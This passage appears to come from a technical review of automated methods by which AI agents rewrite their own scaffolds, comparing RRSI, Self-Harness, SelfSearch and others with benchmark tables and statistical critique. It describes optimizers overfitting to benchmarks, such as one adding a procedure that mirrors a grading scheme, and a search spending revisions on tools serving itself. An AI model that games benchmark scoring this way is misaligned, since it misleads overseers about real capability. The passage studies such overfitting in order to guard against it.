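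Xia, Han and colleagues searched in three domains and then tested the scaffolds on benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Search benchmark | Rounds | Gain there | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20 | 6.0 | 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 20 | 1.1 | 4.7 on JobBench, 3.5 on GDPval, 3.7 on APEX-Agents (all professional office work) |
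| EngDesign (engineering design) | 40 | 4.9 | 4.3 on Frontier-Eng |

They also repeated every search, which few studies do. The two scaffolds differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 0.6 on any other benchmark. Their error estimates are less convincing. The interval for the gain on SWE-bench Verified runs from 1.1 to 4.0 points, but the gain is only nine tasks out of 500. An interval that narrow would require hardly any tasks to have gotten worse, but even two runs of the same scaffold disagree on some tasks.

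The price of the rules is clearest on Harvey LAB, where Xia, Han and colleagues ran the same search with some or all of them switched off. The search used 120 tasks, with 40 more held out:

| Search | Search tasks | Held-out LAB tasks | Average of the three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
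| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

With all the rules, the search's gain on its own tasks fell by two thirds, while its gain on other benchmarks rose from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The four searches performed about the same on the held-out LAB tasks, so someone who had tested only on those would have concluded that the rules made almost no difference.

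The resulting scaffolds suggest why. Meta-Harness, run on the same tasks, added a 730-word procedure that the agent must follow and that mirrors LAB's grading scheme. Its scaffold had the highest search score, 93.0, but beat the seed by only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. RRSI kept four edits from 32 evaluated candidates. One makes the agent check again that its work is complete, and the other three read the finished file back and report what is missing.

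The reviewer that looks for leaked task content seems to have done little directly to limit overfitting. In the coding search, it screened 38 candidates and rejected one, because the optimizer had mislabelled which part of the scaffold the edit changed. The optimizer may have avoided task-specific content because it expected a review, but the study doesn't test this.

### A held-out set that decides every edit

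In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model improves its own scaffold without help from a stronger model. It groups its failures by cause and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system then tests each edit on the search tasks and on a second set of tasks whose traces are hidden from the optimizer. An edit passes if neither score falls and at least one rises. If several pass, the system merges them.

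Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out and report that scores on it rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. But the rule makes this outcome very likely, because it rejects any edit that lowers the score on the second set. The second set therefore serves as a validation set, and the surviving edits' scores on it are partly due to luck. An unbiased score would require a third set that nobody uses until the search is over.

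On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the reported percentages correspond to 43 search tasks and 21 others, with two attempts at each. If a third of the tasks are coin flips, an edit with no effect passes the rule about 30% of the time and, when it does, appears to gain 4 to 5 points on the 21 other tasks. An edit that really is 3 points better passes only about 58% of the time. RELAI-VCL's rule against breaking any solved task would reject even more real improvements, since a coin-flip task can look broken by chance.

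Some of the gains are far too large to be due to chance. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, GLM-5's score on the second set rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. The starting scaffold was minimal, though, so it had plenty of room for improvement.

The usual search rule keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current agent. *PACE* (2026) treats this as a long series of statistical tests without correction, so an agent that follows the rule keeps modifying itself in response to noise. It proposes a test that stays valid no matter how many edits the optimizer tries or how often it checks the results. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the same idea by giving each edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget than the one before. The scaffold stays unchanged when it is unclear whether an edit helps.

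Such tests require large leads on a small benchmark. With two attempts at each of 89 tasks and the same coin-flip assumptions, even an ordinary test of a single edit, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires a lead of about 5 points. If ten edits share that 5% equally, each needs about 8 points. RRSI's early candidate led by seven solved attempts, or 3.9 points, and would have failed both tests.

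### A search without scores

An optimizer can't fit a score that it never sees. In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues let the agent learn only from records of its own earlier edits. One of the two lines of agents has instructions to build abilities that the agent lacks, and the other to get better at changing course when something fails. There is no selection at the end either, since the main results cover the last version of both lines. These are the averages of the two:

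| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna: seed → evolved | DeepSeek V4 Flash: seed → evolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0 → 76.2 | 81.7 → 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3 → 59.2 | 68.3 → 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8 → 50.0 | 65.2 → 72.5 |

Of the 12 results behind these averages, ten improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. Yang and colleagues ran only one search per model family, so any single gain could be due to chance, but luck in choosing a winner can't explain the overall pattern. A more likely explanation is that editing an agent's code is a coding task. The agents built tools for replacing exact text, viewing part of a file and searching without adding too much text to the prompt. They later used the replacement tool on about three quarters of the benchmark tasks.

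Removing the score removes two of the main causes of overfitting, because the search has no benchmark traces to copy from and no lucky scores to select. But the search can still fit whatever it does observe. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimizer, four of the ten revisions in each line went into a tool for reading records of editing sessions, which the final agents did not use on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. This did no obvious harm, but those revisions served the search's own activity instead of the work the agent was meant to do.

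The optimizer can also learn about benchmarks during its training, as probably happened with ALFWorld. Yang and colleagues also refined the prompts over several pilot searches, but they did this by reading the agents' edits, not by testing on benchmarks.

The drawback is that the search gives no way to tell whether an edit hurts performance on real tasks, or which faults appear only in other kinds of work. Yang and colleagues' two score-guided searches did no better overall, but they had only ten development tasks, so they are a weak test of how useful scores are.

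### Results from other researchers

All of these results for HarnessCompass and SelfSearch come from the systems' own developers. Other researchers have tested RRSI and Self-Harness and found weaker results. In the TransHarness comparison, Xia and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points for each, and no RRSI candidate had passed RRSI's own acceptance rule.

This doesn't show that the rule is faulty, because RRSI kept four edits from 32 candidates on Harvey LAB, and at that rate four candidates in a row would all fail more than half the time. Keeping the seed is also the right decision when no candidate is convincing. But the search had used 389 million tokens by then, so a cautious rule can use a lot of compute and still return the seed.

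*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested RRSI with two base models and two benchmarks on streams of tasks, where the agent's result on each task counts before the search can learn from it. RRSI's success rate was 1.0, 0.9 and 4.5 points higher than that of an agent that never changed in three settings, and 4.5 points lower in the fourth. RRSI used 2.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens in total, and checking scaffolds accounted for 94% of the cost of updating. An agent that only kept a short file of notes on its failures, without testing any candidates, did better than RRSI in all four settings.

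These differences are a few tasks out of 89 or 105, and learning from a stream of tasks is harder than returning to the same tasks for 20 rounds. The study is therefore weak evidence against RRSI's transfer results, but good evidence that RRSI's checks cost a lot. The LAB experiment is still the best evidence that restraint itself helps, because its searches differed only in their rules.

### Which rules could a human team adopt?

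Most of these rules work the same way whether a person or an automated search writes the edits. A team can run its unchanged agent several times to learn how much the score varies, test one change at a time, limit the extra cost per additional solved task, and log every attempt, including failures. A colleague who hasn't read the traces can review each change using the test in HarnessCompass's instructions, which is whether the change would help with a library nobody has seen before. ForgeCode's switch to brief reasoning after ten messages doesn't name any task, so a text search for task names would miss it, but a reviewer could ask where the number ten came from.

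Engineers can't forget tasks they have read, whereas a new search starts with no record of them. A team can therefore hide some tasks from its engineers from the beginning and have someone outside the team test changes on them, reporting only whether a change passed.

Engineers could also follow SelfSearch and develop without benchmark scores, guided by the problems they meet in daily use. ForgeCode's developers started similarly, and their agent's habit of asking the user questions then lowered its score on Terminal-Bench. Reading a few failed runs is enough to find a fault like that, so a team could study a small share of the tasks and hold out the rest.
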